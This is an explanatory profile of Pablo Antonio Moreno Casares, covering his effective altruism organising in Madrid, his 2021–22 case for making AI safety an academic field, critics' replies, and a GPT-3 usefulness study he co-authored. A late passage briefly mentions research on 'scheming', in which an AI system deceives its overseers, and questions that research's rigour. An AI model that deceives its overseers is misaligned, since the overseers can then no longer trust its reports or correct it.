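# Pablo Antonio Moreno Casares: community building in EA Spain and AI safety outreach

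## What did Moreno do in the Spanish effective altruism community?

Pablo Antonio Moreno Casares is a Spanish quantum computing researcher who helped organise the effective altruism group in Madrid from about 2018 until the pandemic. He has since tried to interest academics in AI safety. He did his doctorate on quantum algorithms at the Complutense University of Madrid, then worked for a quantum-computing start-up. He writes as PabloAMC on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site. In his profile on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical AI safety research, he calls himself an "Effective Altruism organiser of the group in Madrid". Nearly all public information about his organising comes from his own posts and comments.

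Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. EA Barcelona introduces it to newcomers as "a philosophy, a research field and a global community". The movement is young. Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a share of their income to charity, dates from 2009, the name "effective altruism" from 2011, and the first EA Global conference from 2013. Some members work on poverty or the treatment of farmed animals. Others work on existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Many of these people are longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Much of the early support for AI safety, the research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, came from longtermists.

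### From Oxford to Madrid

Moreno came to effective altruism through a concern about poverty. In early 2018, halfway through a master's degree at Oxford, he went to a talk on how to make the best use of one's money by Catherine Hollander of GiveWell, an organisation that looks for the most cost-effective charities. Commenting years later as PabloAMC, he recalled that he met Darius Meissner there, who invited him to dinner afterwards and took the time to understand him. Meissner suggested that eating animals might be wrong. Moreno answered that he cared more about the environmental reasons, though he now suspects he was only repeating what he had heard other people say. The conversation still started him towards vegetarianism.

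Moreno was less convinced by longtermism. The Oxford group gave him a couple of books and invited him to another talk, which focused on the long-term future and left him with two doubts. He found the arguments for its "astronomical" importance fuzzy, and he could not see what to do about it. He could stop eating meat or give money away, but the longtermists wanted him to change career, which "felt probably too much". He liked some of the career-planning events he attended next, but a second careers retreat put him off, with "too much crazy conversation around paperclips and the sort". This refers to a thought experiment in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything within reach into them. Someone at the retreat also argued for having fewer children to free up time for doing good. He thinks longtermism played a small part in his choice of doctorate.

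Moreno never seems to have needed longtermism. In another comment, he pointed out that people can work on pandemics or AI safety simply to prevent global catastrophes, without any special view about the far future. He wanted the movement to commit only to doing "the most good" and to leave everything else, including longtermism, open to debate. This helps explain how he came to feel closer to AI safety than to any other cause, even though the paperclip talk had repelled him.

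Back in Madrid, Moreno did not know that an effective altruism group was forming there. He liked going to entrepreneurship events, and one he attended at Google's campus in the city was an introduction to effective altruism. He was unsure whether he would stay involved, but says he did because Pablo Melchor was "very welcoming, and willing to listen". The group needed someone to help with events, and Moreno did that "more or less until covid happened". He also remembers feeling defensive with Jaime Sevilla, later a good friend, who asked what interested him most and urged him to get on with organising.

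Melchor's account is consistent with this. An entrepreneur for 18 years, he discovered effective altruism in early 2018, co-founded EA Spain, and spent about a year and a half on community building (organising groups, events and courses to attract and keep members), partly funded by a grant from the Centre for Effective Altruism. He names Sevilla and "two other Pablos (Moreno and Villalobos)" among the people he worked with. His account therefore places Moreno on the early team, though Moreno himself says he joined a group that others had started. Neither man lists the events Moreno worked on.

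*Reflections on EA Spain's First National Retreat* (Williams, Brennan and Lara, 2025) describes the group's twelve months of weekly activities, several larger events and a weekend retreat in 2019 that about a dozen people attended. Melanie Brennan, who organises in Barcelona, recalls in *EA Barcelona: our first year of impact* that people knew the Madrid circle of those years as "Jaime and the Pablos".

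Several other people in the community are also named Pablo, and it is easy to credit Moreno with their work by mistake. Pablo Melchor led the Madrid group and later founded Ayuda Efectiva, a platform for donations to effective charities. Pablo Villalobos helped revive the Madrid group in 2024. Pablo Rosado, a data scientist at Our World in Data, helped restart the Barcelona group from 2021.

Melchor turned to Ayuda Efectiva in 2019, and the pandemic followed. Moreno says only that "big changes happened and we became more international", which resulted in one large Spanish-speaking group. Sevilla (2022) writes in *The Spanish-Speaking Effective Altruism community is awesome* that separate efforts in Spain, Argentina and elsewhere had languished because nobody worked on them full time, and that merging the Spanish and Argentine online workspaces did not help for long. In the summer of 2021,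 Sandra Malagón and Laura González sought a grant to build the community professionally. Within about a year and a half, they had reached around 150 people and run some 40 groups of the introductory fellowship in Spanish, a free reading course with volunteer-led discussions. Sevilla, who admits to "fanboying", credits the two of them and local leaders in Latin America. The growth came after Moreno's time as an events organiser, and mostly in Latin America. By the end of 2023, Brennan was reporting that several of the paid organisers had stepped down and that activity had fallen.

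Moreno also planned a university group in Madrid. Asking about a programme's deadline under the username PabloAMC, Moreno wrote that "we are opening an university group" there, though it was not yet set up. Brennan, looking ahead to 2024, believed that a student group then planned in Barcelona would be the first in Spain, so the Madrid group probably came to little and may never have started.

### Fellowships and conferences

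By April 2022, Moreno had also facilitated "a couple of virtual intro fellowships" and attended two EA Global conferences, besides helping in Madrid and taking part in AI safety training, according to *A tough career decision* (2022). In the same post, he asked readers how to start an effective altruism group at the start-up he expected to join. A former Google employee replied that most colleagues there had come across effective altruism through the company's donation matching, and that a yearly giving week with outside speakers had worked well. The same reader added, only half joking, that laptop stickers might be enough.

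Both conferences were in London, in 2019 and 2021. He had a definite purpose for the second, as he was finishing his doctorate, wanted a postdoctoral post in AI safety and was applying for a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology. As soon as the organisers admitted him, he used the conference app to book meetings, mostly with strangers whose workplaces might be useful to him. He discussed his research proposal for half an hour each with people including the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving and managers of the movement's Long-Term Future Fund. The institute later rejected the proposal. He also asked people how they managed the personal sacrifices that an impactful career can require. Nobody had a complete solution, and he had not expected one, but talking helped.

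He was struck by how easily he could talk to people of much higher standing. He wrote afterwards that people without a reputation often struggle to get a conversation at all at academic conferences. He advised thinking beforehand about what to ask, saying this makes the meeting better for both sides. He had mostly skipped the workshops and speed meetings, and thought he should probably have sought out people newer to the field to help them. He complained that too few participants wore masks, given that an infection could have stranded him abroad. He also once felt "needlessly excluded from a conversation", which he thought especially harmful when it happens to a newcomer.

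### How to treat newcomers

That complaint fits a view he has expressed in several places. He told the story of his Oxford dinner in reply to an organiser who had recommended sudden trips and retreats to draw students in. Moreno agreed that such turning points exist but thought the important ones were "often connected to people". He concluded that effective altruism is socially demanding because it requires doing things most people do not do, and that newcomers therefore need time and space to learn. He recommended reading, and the movement has plenty of material. The same introduction may not work for everyone. Moreno noted that his own route had been very different from that of friends like Sevilla, who arrived through the rationalist community, a circle of people interested in reasoning well.

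He applied the same thinking to vegan campaigning. He argued that it is naive to treat people as perfect reasoners who will change their behavior when they hear a smart argument. A protest that requires refusing to eat with others, or something close to it, makes veganism look like a narrow identity that would strain people's social lives, and those who expect that strain will stay away. He preferred to invite people to try a meatless Monday and discover that the change is easy, though he allowed that confrontation might have its place later. His evidence for these views is mainly his own experience, including a case where the books and the talk failed. But he stayed, and people who drifted away might give other reasons.

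His fullest statement is *The Effective Altruism culture* (2022). The movement's prospects, he argues there, depend less on its wealth or on how many members it places in key institutions than on whether it remains curious, truth-seeking, committed and welcoming. A movement that loses those habits can no longer correct its idea of what does the most good, and it will not persuade anyone outside. He admires the concern for evidence and the appetite for risk that came from California's Bay Area, and the empathy for distant people, animals and future generations that he traces to the founders' utilitarianism. Then he lists what could go wrong:

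- Generous funding can look self-serving from outside, and can bend the judgement of those who receive it.
- Recruiting at elite universities makes sense, but it can slide into contempt for people who studied elsewhere. He saw this particularly in AI safety, with its notion that the field only needs "really really smart people".
- Deference produces stock advice. He had heard people tell newcomers to "just go and do AI Safety" without asking about their situation. Deference to GiveWell may likewise discourage anyone who wants to found a charity of a new kind.
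- An in-group can forget how strange its beliefs sound. Handing clever people a set of compressed arguments does not make them longtermists.
- Members may dismiss ordinary ways of solving problems. GiveWell had lately begun to recommend water purification, which most members, Moreno guessed, would have written off because it had not been on the list before. He thought some of them too quick to dismiss universities in the same way.

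He described these as dangers to watch for and did not say that the movement as a whole had already succumbed to them. One commenter thought this was too mild. Drawing on conversations with group organisers, and admitting to having no data, the commenter described young members who burned out after following a high-status organisation's career advice, and others who stopped coming to events because they dreaded being asked what they did for work. Someone replied that this was too strong, since most people in the movement were caring and friendly, but conceded that the rare disrespectful moment is exactly what drives new people away.

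A commenter named James raised a harder objection. He wrote that inclusiveness is normally a good rule, but that effective altruism may be an exception. If most of its impact comes from a few exceptionally able people, he wrote, "I want EA to be elitist". He was uncomfortable saying this and unsure that the premise was true. Moreno answered that there are degrees, and that organisers can put more of their effort into elite universities without being dismissive of anyone already in the community. James agreed completely. But Moreno's answer addresses how organisers treat people and doesn't change how money and organisers' time are divided. A group in Madrid or Barcelona still has to compete for both with one in Oxford, where Moreno first heard of the movement.

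Years later, Holly Elmore, a campaigner with PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of the most advanced AI, argued that anyone using the movement's name shares responsibility for its leaders' dealings with AI companies. PabloAMC replied that he saw little top-down leadership. He found his local community "fairly non judgemental" and said it included people who ran giving organisations and others who lived ordinary lives while keeping a trial pledge. He was unsure whether working with the companies had been a mistake, but he blamed people in leadership positions for failing to flag the fraud at FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor. He said the movement had led him to become vegetarian and pledge to give away 10% of his income.

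### The groups since 2024

Others now run the Madrid group. Williams and colleagues date its revival to 2024 and name Tristan Williams, Pablo Villalobos, Joaquin Wu Lin and, somewhat later, Sebastián Ortega as the organisers, with new leaders coming in during 2025. One of the newer coordinators, Osmani Redondo, also founded AI Safety Madrid. In April 2026 Redondo organised the *First In-Person Event of IAS (Spanish-speaking AI Safety Community)* in the city, with the group's support. EA Madrid invites beginners to a monthly discussion of topics such as AI, animal welfare and climate change.

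Barcelona had meanwhile become the centre of activity in Spain. In *The reality of long-term EA community building* (2026), its organisers Melanie Brennan and Anthony Lara report that active membership rose from about 20 in 2023 to about 50 in 2025, on grants that paid for little more than one full-time post. In October 2025 the EA Infrastructure Fund, which had made the grants, told them they no longer met its bar, without giving concrete reasons. Another funder declined to step in, and they decided to hand the group over to volunteers, expecting it to shrink. They partly blame themselves for focusing on events and doing too little to find other funding. They also think funders now want specific results, which community building can rarely guarantee.

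In *Running a professional engine on hobbyist fuel*, Lara (2026) explains why community building is hard to measure. An organiser can count events, attendance and pledges, but most of the work consists of conversations and introductions whose effects appear months or years later, if at all. For example, an exchange student attended for a semester, went home and later influenced an employer to give €12,000 to effective charities. Funders who reward whatever is easiest to count may therefore overlook the most useful groups. One evaluator remarked to the Barcelona team, almost in passing, that the fund's way of assessing such grants was probably not the right one.

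Lara grants that funders face real trade-offs. The examples do not settle the matter in the organisers' favour, because they are organisers' recollections of people who changed course after attending, and nobody can say what those people would have done otherwise. Moreno stayed because Melchor listened to him at an event in 2018. Attendance figures would not have shown that, but he might have found his way to AI safety anyway. When someone in the community asked whether the Barcelona team had a model of the difference its work made, Lara had no clear answer, and still had none in March 2026.

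## Why did he want AI safety to become an academic field?

By September 2021, Moreno had spent almost three years learning about AI safety alongside his doctorate. In *How to get more academics enthusiastic about doing AI safety* (2021), a post on the EA Forum, he wrote that students could join training programmes such as the AI Safety Camp, but that the field was short of senior researchers. Funding was growing, though most of it went to a few university centres, independent institutes and companies. He thought many other good institutions could be doing the research but were not.

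He suggested telling senior academics that AI safety is an interesting problem and could also matter for making systems reliable. He saw no need to convince them of longtermism first. He wanted ideas that a fund could pay for, and the only precedent he knew of was a $5,000 grant for an event at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

The best answer implied that he was working on the wrong obstacle. A reader wrote that academics choose work that is doable, important, interesting, publishable and fundable, and that importance and interest were smaller difficulties than judging quality. In much of machine learning, a reviewer can check whether a new method beats the best previous score on a standard test. AI safety had no test that people believed in, so a trusted expert had to think hard about each paper, which made the work harder to do, publish and fund. More experts would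 help, but an academic might need a year or two to become one, with little to publish in the meantime. The reader expected gradual growth, and recommended events that would give academics enough background to judge safety papers somewhat better.

FAR.AI, a research non-profit, now runs events much like this. Its *London Alignment Workshop* (2026) followed workshops in San Diego, Singapore, Vienna, New Orleans and San Francisco. The series brings together machine-learning researchers to discuss the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

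Another reader proposed a list of open problems like the 23 that David Hilbert presented in 1900, which gave mathematics an agenda. Moreno's later posts come close to this idea.

### A journal for the field

Someone else suggested founding a journal and getting prestigious people, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell, to publish in it. A sceptic pointed to Distill, an online machine-learning journal admired for its presentation, which had gone on hiatus that year. Its senior editors could spend 50 hours on a single draft. One reader thought a funder could fix this by paying for junior practitioners and designers. The sceptic replied that for at least the first six months, training people to share an editor's taste takes more work than doing the job alone. A journal would need at least two full-time editors, and few good researchers want to give up research to run one. The sceptic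 later regretted sounding so negative and said a new attempt would be exciting.

Others had already proposed the idea. *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* (2021) argued that conference reviewers rarely judge a paper by what matters to alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making AI pursue what people want. Work that appears only online may get no deep review. A critic replied that a journal certifies quality only if it has prestige, which a new journal lacks.

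In 2026 Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay set out to try it anyway with the Alignment Journal. They are its managing editors, and they have a software lead and a head of operations, which partly answers the objection about Distill. They also plan to pay reviewers, most likely $500 to $2,000 a paper, and to publish a reviewer's guide to each accepted article. The senior editors include professors at MIT, Stanford and University College London. Geoffrey Irving, who discussed Moreno's research proposal with him in London in 2021, is an adviser. The editors have said that the project could fail. The journal began with invited papers, and they planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026.

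Riedel and MacKinlay started it because they think theoretical and conceptual safety work, which may not improve scores on any accepted test, is hard to publish at the main conferences. Moreno, by contrast, wrote in 2021 that publishing technical safety work there did not seem to be a problem.

### Why money could not buy the experts

Moreno returned to the shortage of senior people in March 2022, when he had to choose between a postdoctoral post in AI safety and a well-paid job in quantum computing. In *Meditations on careers in AI Safety* (2022), he wrote that his family had asked why the movement couldn't hire the world's leading machine-learning experts to solve the problem if it had so much money and thought the problem so important.

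Moreno listed the explanations he had heard and found several weak. Some people said the experts did not understand the problem well enough, but he thought this was hard to reconcile with their recognising its importance. Others wanted the field to grow slowly, to protect its reputation and the quality of its research. He replied that this was a reason to hire experts before students. He also doubted that the field was so young that beginners could do almost as well as professors. Even if researchers still had to invent the tools, he thought people with AI expertise were more likely to invent them.

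Other explanations were that experts might find the problem dull or remote, or might feel responsible for their research groups and believe that they contributed more where they were. Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, thought that senior people are less inclined to change field. The explanation Moreno liked best was that experts prefer problems concrete enough to have toy versions they can play with. His evidence was a tweet and a comment on the blog of Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, and he admitted that it was unclear. Aaronson later worked on AI safety as a visiting researcher at OpenAI, where one of his subjects was how to watermark AI-generated output, the kind of well-defined problem Moreno had in mind.

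Moreno concluded that the "number 1 priority" was to make AI safety concrete enough for researchers to become absorbed in small subproblems, even if these did not solve the whole problem. This conclusion relies heavily on one explanation out of about ten. A professor who stays in their current field out of loyalty to a research group, or because the danger seems far off, will not switch to AI safety just because its problems are better defined.

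Readers made some of the same points in their replies. One observed that machine learning experts are not AI safety experts, and might need a year or more to become productive. Another noted that the deep learning pioneers Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio all still held academic posts, so they evidently cared about something besides pay. A third suggested that Moreno develop the concrete problems himself. Moreno agreed that this would be a good aim for the postdoc, but said he would need a couple of years in the field before he could pose good questions. His own proposal, to use models of cause and effect to help AI systems learn human values, had already been criticized as too high-level.

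He also wrote that he wanted an academic post in particular because AI safety leaned heavily towards industry, and a field made up of blog posts and high-level ideas could end in "a reputation crisis".

### The case for universities

Five days later Moreno set out his whole argument in *The role of academia in AI Safety*, writing as PabloAMC (2022). He began with how the movement presents itself. He accepted that existential risk is real but thought people could explain why AI safety matters without invoking it. Arguments that multiply a small probability by an enormous loss can make listeners feel, as he had, that they are victims of "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger extracts money by promising an absurdly large reward.

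The founders of AI safety had relied on independent researchers and on centres such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), because they thought universities were not ready for the subject. Moreno accepted most of the usual complaints about universities, including bureaucracy, slowness, obsession with credentials and poor peer review. But he argued that people outside science look to universities to tell knowledge from quackery, and that academia pushes researchers hard to produce definite results.

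Many people in AI safety called the field pre-paradigmatic, meaning that it had no agreed problems, methods or standards of success. In the most disputed step of his argument, Moreno said the field had to "get over it, or risk building castles in the air". He thought it could have several paradigms at once but needed at least one, so that researchers could work on subproblems and tell whether they were making progress. He also thought that writing for peer review would make them offer definite solutions to definite problems and bring quick feedback, and that universities would supply mentors.

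Moreno therefore thought independent research should become the exception. He wrote that contributing to modern science takes expertise, and that the field needed experts on the tools of machine learning, "not volunteers". He added, a little sadly, that he and his readers might not be the right people to solve the problem. He welcomed the Future of Life Institute's attempt to form an academic community around the subject. The field still had too few senior mentors, so he wanted people to begin by defining subproblems carefully, as mathematicians do. Established researchers could then try one without first mastering the whole subject.

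Two days later he published *Pitching AI Safety in 3 sentences* (2022), an example of the style he was recommending. He argued that AGI could be very useful, but that nobody can specify every action such a system should take, or a single objective for it to pursue. He described AI safety as building systems that learn what people want, and said very few people work on it. He said the pitch had drawn a couple of "wow, that seems important indeed" reactions. The post got 7 points in readers' votes and no comments. His two longer posts that month got 88 and 71 points, the highest scores of anything he had posted on the forum as PabloAMC by 2025.

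### What his critics said

Chris Leong, another community organiser, worried that academics who never hear about existential risk, the central danger, might work on something else. He had once avoided talking about AI safety for fear of seeming weird, and had come to see that as a mistake. He wanted to widen what academics could publish. Moreno preferred to work within the existing rules, which keep out useless articles and measure progress. He also said that people grow defensive when someone tells them that everyone could die unless they change their research.

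Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, separated the post into four claims and found some of them uncontroversial. He agreed that more useful research in universities would be good, but doubted that money alone would produce it. He suspected that if a donor endowed a professorship in AGI safety, the university would continue its existing research and add the words "AGI safety" to its press releases. On paradigms, he wrote that "you can't just wish that into existence!" In his view, researchers had no paradigm because they were still looking for the right one.

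Jaime Sevilla, Moreno's friend from Madrid, took a more modest view. He thought the effective altruism community was better at stating problems and making grants, while academics were better at solving problems that were already defined. He thought the community should create AI safety's equivalent of ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, and leave academics to build the equivalent of AlexNet, the neural network that won the contest in 2012 and set off the deep-learning boom.

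Byrnes doubted that academics had even that advantage. He said mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network computes its answers, had been a well-defined problem for at least two years, and that Chris Olah and his collaborators had made much of the progress at the companies OpenAI and Anthropic. Sevilla answered that interpretability in the broader sense owed a great deal to universities, which had contributed SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods of explaining a model's predictions. But he revised his claim to cover "academia + industry" and agreed that a given person would probably get more done at a non-profit than in a university. He still argued that universities and industry make progress even with many mediocre people, whereas the effective altruism community's successes depended on a few exceptional ones.

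Simon Skade, another commenter, thought that academia might solve the problem in 100 years, but that the world had only ten. He also argued that the pressure to publish would lead researchers to choose work that is easy to do with current systems and to refine small subproblems, leaving the core difficulty untouched. Skade expected AGI to differ considerably from current systems. He wanted a few people as good as Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, more than many very good ones.

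Moreno called this a bit exaggerated. He thought researchers would probably chase some easy results, but that this was better than being unable to measure progress at all. He also believed that deep learning was the only visible route to AGI, which would make research on current systems worthwhile. The most capable systems are still deep-learning models, which supports his side of that exchange so far but does not answer Skade's point about incentives.

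Lukas Gloor raised the strongest objection. He argued that to simplify a problem usefully, you must already know which parts matter, and in a pre-paradigmatic field that may be the hardest part. If the problem is simplified badly, academics will solve something easier while thinking they have solved alignment. Moreno replied that even MIRI used simplified problems, such as how to program a Jupiter-sized computer to make as much diamond as possible, and that good researchers usually know where to stop simplifying. Gloor thought the attempt was worth making but expected it to fail. In his experience, progress in pre-paradigmatic fields comes from one person or a tight-knit group, and most people with that kind of originality had already come to AI safety.

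Dan Hendrycks, later director of the Center for AI Safety, had meanwhile posted a partial answer to both men. His paper *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* already contained several dozen project ideas, so some of the work of defining problems that Moreno wanted had begun. But Hendrycks warned that the ideas were not equally concrete. It was easier to start work on making AI honest than on clarifying which values it should have. That fits Gloor's worry, since a researcher looking for a well-defined problem will tend to choose honesty.

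Moreno conceded the most to Byrnes. He said he had never meant that funders should stop paying independent researchers, only that the community should promote academic careers more. Byrnes then proposed choosing between a university, a company, a non-profit and independent research for each project, depending on the person and the work. Moreno agreed, and recast his argument as a call to widen academic opportunities and engage more with academics. Hardly anyone in the discussion disagreed with that, but it is a much weaker claim than the one in his post, that the problem would not get solved without academia.

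### What happened when someone asked academics

Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in Tübingen, tried the kind of outreach Moreno had been asking about. By October 2022 he had discussed AI safety with 100 to 200 academics, most of them doctoral students, in private chats, at talks and beside a poster headed "AI safety introduction—questions welcome". In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, Hobbhahn (2022) described the academics as more open than he had expected.

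Much of what he found supports Moreno. People took him less seriously when he began with extinction, and more of them were interested when he began with a technical problem, such as the fact that nobody can see why a neural network does what it does. They ignored blog posts but read papers, and a preprint was enough, even without peer review. Suggestions close to a person's existing research worked best.

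Hobbhahn's results were less encouraging. Even people who agreed that the problem was serious, and knew how they could help, rarely changed what they did. Many preferred to make their current work sound like safety research, much as Byrnes had predicted of universities. Postdocs and professors, whom Moreno most wanted to reach, were the most dismissive, although Hobbhahn had spoken to only a handful of professors. He stopped trying to convert anyone and settled for explaining why some people worry, partly because these academics would one day review papers and advise students.

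These are Moreno's own impressions, and he did not compare pitches systematically. An academic who had spoken to 30 to 50 faculty members about AI safety broadly agreed with him, but added that conservative colleagues often responded well to arguments about extinction. So Moreno's advice to leave extinction out may suit some audiences better than others.

### Universities since then

Universities may have contributed more to AI safety than either side of the 2022 debate acknowledged. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) estimated, with low confidence, that academics in neighbouring areas were already contributing at least as much as the effective altruism community, to within an order of magnitude. In *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* (2023), a doctoral student in Amsterdam predicted that public interest would increase academia's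 share of the work. Commenters expected the newcomers to work mostly on near-term problems, because the main conferences publish that kind of research.

Interest in AI safety did grow. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, calls it a "super, super hot topic" among students. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. But companies and non-profits do a growing share of the research. Training a leading model in 2025 took over 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, which no computer science department can afford. Many researchers believe they need to join a company to study the best systems. Hobbhahn, who now runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that "three months at the frontier is like three years" elsewhere, and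 that even the fastest conferences take about three months.

Moreno's claim that the work would not get done without universities therefore looks too strong, and his hope that peer review would give quick feedback looks too optimistic. His worry about reputation has held up better. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Saphra compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion.

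The separation also harms the research. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream academic venues. One group of researchers has compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system deceives its overseers, with the ape-language research of 50 years ago, when scientists who wanted a result read too much into what they saw. The group points out that most people who write scheming papers belong to one close-knit community. Companies have a different problem. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers, mostly for how they would look, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start.

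New organisations continue to form outside universities. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that in June 2026, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and the research group Timaeus founded a non-profit called Sequent to look for ways of making far more capable AI safe. But a reader of Transformer objected that its article made the field sound more closed than it is. Most MATS scholars publish at a main conference, the reader wrote, and the UK institute had made a big push to involve traditional academics, including a £15 million round of grants. The reader also wrote that the institute could pay for only half the projects it wanted to support, whereas Moreno had told Byrnes in 2022 that he didn't think money was the issue.

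## How did he help researchers in Spain find a way into AI safety?

On 7 January 2023, a user called Antb posted a request for help, *Looking for Spanish AI Alignment Researchers*, on LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers write. Antb wanted to do a doctorate on alignment but had found no academic research on it in Spain, where they lived. Most of the field was in the United States and Britain, and moving there would have been too difficult. Antb had a background in software security, brain-computer interfaces and computational neuroscience, but was open to almost any alignment topic.

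Moreno replied with a list of everyone he knew of. Jaime Sevilla, his friend from the Madrid group, led Epoch AI, which studies and forecasts AI progress. Juan Rocamonde worked full time on alignment at FAR.AI, and Adrià Garriga-Alonso did the same at Redwood Research, another non-profit. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor who split his time between Valencia and Cambridge, had been in AI safety for quite a while and was mostly interested in measuring intelligence. A couple of professors at Carlos III University in Madrid "could be friendly to these topics", though Moreno did not know whether they would make AI safety their main subject.

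He said that someone who wanted to stay in Spain should probably join Hernández-Orallo's group, and he offered to introduce Antb to the professor. He also mentioned the Spanish-speaking effective altruism community. Another comment included a link for joining it, and someone else offered an invitation to a Telegram group that was collecting information on where people in Europe were.

Antb needed a supervisor, which explains the advice. Sevilla, Rocamonde and Garriga-Alonso all worked for organisations that do not award doctorates, and the Madrid professors were uncertain. That left one group in Spain, and it specialised in a different area from Antb. Antb did not reply in the thread, so it is unclear whether the introduction took place.

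Some of the people on the list have since moved. Garriga-Alonso went from Redwood to FAR.AI, where he reverse-engineered a neural network that plans ahead, and MATS now describes him as an independent researcher. FAR.AI's staff page, *Meet the people behind FAR.AI*, does not list Rocamonde among the technical staff, and it is unclear where he works now. Sevilla is still at Epoch AI, as chief executive, and in May 2026 he and Luke Emberson estimated that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the computing capacity to meet it. The 2026 AI evaluation course that Moreno helped set up takes place in Valencia, Hernández-Orallo's base in Spain.

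Moreno recommended the Valencia laboratory on LessWrong at least once more, to someone interested in testing AI models for safety. He also gave advice there that would suit people with no such group nearby. Replying to a post in favour of independent research, he wrote that people who work alone may take longer to produce anything good, because intuition develops slowly and supervision makes everything easier. He suggested finding a good supervisor in another field who was happy for the student to work on safety and whose methods would be useful for it. In Spain this would open up many more departments, although the student would still have to look elsewhere for advice on safety itself.

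### An internship and a test of GPT-3

Moreno could vouch for Hernández-Orallo because he had done an internship with him in the summer of 2021. The internship led to what Moreno called a "rather lucky" publication at AAAI, one of the main AI conferences. Moreno also took part in two AI Safety Camps and facilitated introductory courses on AI safety during his doctorate.

In *How General-Purpose Is a Language Model?*, Moreno Casares, Loe and colleagues (2022) asked whether ordinary people gain anything by using a language model, once they count their own time. They thought published results gave too favorable a picture, because researchers tended to pick the tasks and prompts that worked best and to overlook any nonsense that followed a correct answer.

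They compared two costs. For a person working without the model, the average cost of a task is:

L + βG

Here G is the effort of doing the task, and L is the loss, which runs from 0 for a very useful answer to 1 for a useless one. The weight β sets how much effort matters compared with quality. For a person who uses the model, and reuses the same form of prompt for n similar tasks, the average cost is:

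αD/n + L + γ(W + U) + δV

D is the effort of devising the prompt, which matters less the more often the person reuses the prompt. W is the effort of adapting the prompt to each case, U is the effort of extracting the answer from the model's output, and V is the effort of checking it. The other Greek letters are again weights. Extraction can be awkward. In one of their examples, a model completes "The sum of 13 and 2 is" with "15, and the sum of 13 and 2 is 17", which is correct only if the reader stops at the comma.

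To measure these quantities, the team gave volunteers four kinds of task: calculating discounts, emailing a customer about how an investment had performed, proposing a dish from a list of ingredients and utensils, and writing a song about animals for a two-year-old. Thirty-six people wrote prompts for GPT-3, then a leading language model from OpenAI, and rated its answers. Another 34 did the tasks themselves and rated their own answers.

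Using GPT-3 took longer than working unaided in every task except the song, where the team found no clear difference. The answers were no better with GPT-3. The average loss for discounts was 0.61 with GPT-3 and 0.31 without it, and for emails 0.59 with it and 0.38 without. The ratings were equal for dishes and songs. But people may have rated their own work generously, and the answers were not always comparable. When asked for a dish, people named one, while GPT-3 often wrote a whole recipe using ingredients that were not available.

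The team also wanted to know whether the model failed because it lacked the ability to do a task or because it misunderstood the request. They considered misunderstanding usually more dangerous. For example, a model asked for the ingredients of a "brownie bomb" could respond with instructions for a real bomb. They reasoned that a model that understands a request should do well on very easy cases and get worse as the cases get harder. But on the easiest discount problem, a team member who scored the answers found an average loss of 0.71, which suggests that GPT-3 often misunderstood the request. The method could not separate the two kinds of failure for emails and songs.

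All of this concerns GPT-3. The team expected the results to change as models became more accurate and people learned to prompt them, and current models are far more capable.

At least some of the volunteers probably came from the EA Forum. The paper mentions only "posts in social networks and internet forums", but on 16 August 2021 PabloAMC asked the forum's readers to give an hour to a small research project related to AI safety by filling in one or two questionnaires over the next two weeks. The five research centres he named match the affiliations listed in the paper. The study's figures are also consistent with his request, since one group filled in two questionnaires and the other filled in one, and the 52 hours of work come to about 45 minutes a person. The request got 4 points and no comments, so it may not have brought in many people. Those who came were probably more interested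 in AI than the ordinary users the team had in mind.

### The hub he planned

In March 2022, Moreno replied to a comment on *Meditations on careers in AI Safety* that he planned to do a postdoc abroad and then return to Spain, because one professor there was already interested in AI safety and he could build "a small hub". He did not name the professor, but a few weeks later he wrote that he might one day work in Valencia with Hernández-Orallo.

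The postdoc would have been in Chicago with Victor Veitch, who works on causality, the study of what causes what rather than what merely occurs together. Moreno had written to Veitch without an introduction, and Veitch was willing to take him if he could work more or less independently. The Long-Term Future Fund agreed to pay. Moreno thought causality mattered for AI safety because human preferences, which nobody can observe directly, can act as a hidden factor behind people's behaviour and mislead a system that tries to learn from it.

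A commenter called Ilya partly disagreed. He said that "causal representation learning", the label Moreno was using, covered several quite different problems, and that machine-learning researchers were often reinventing older work on causality, and doing it badly. He also objected that no statistical method can predict situations for which there are no data. Moreno accepted most of this. He said he had been inaccurate and had meant methods for applying what a system has learned in one setting to another.

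In April, PabloAMC announced that he would probably turn down the postdoc and work remotely for Xanadu, one of three quantum-computing companies that had offered him a job. His reasons were partly personal, but the job would also teach him more general machine learning and software engineering and let him keep publishing. He said he was reluctant and asked readers to tell him if they thought the decision was a mistake. Several said it was reasonable, and one recommended finding some form of accountability so that he would not drift from his plan.

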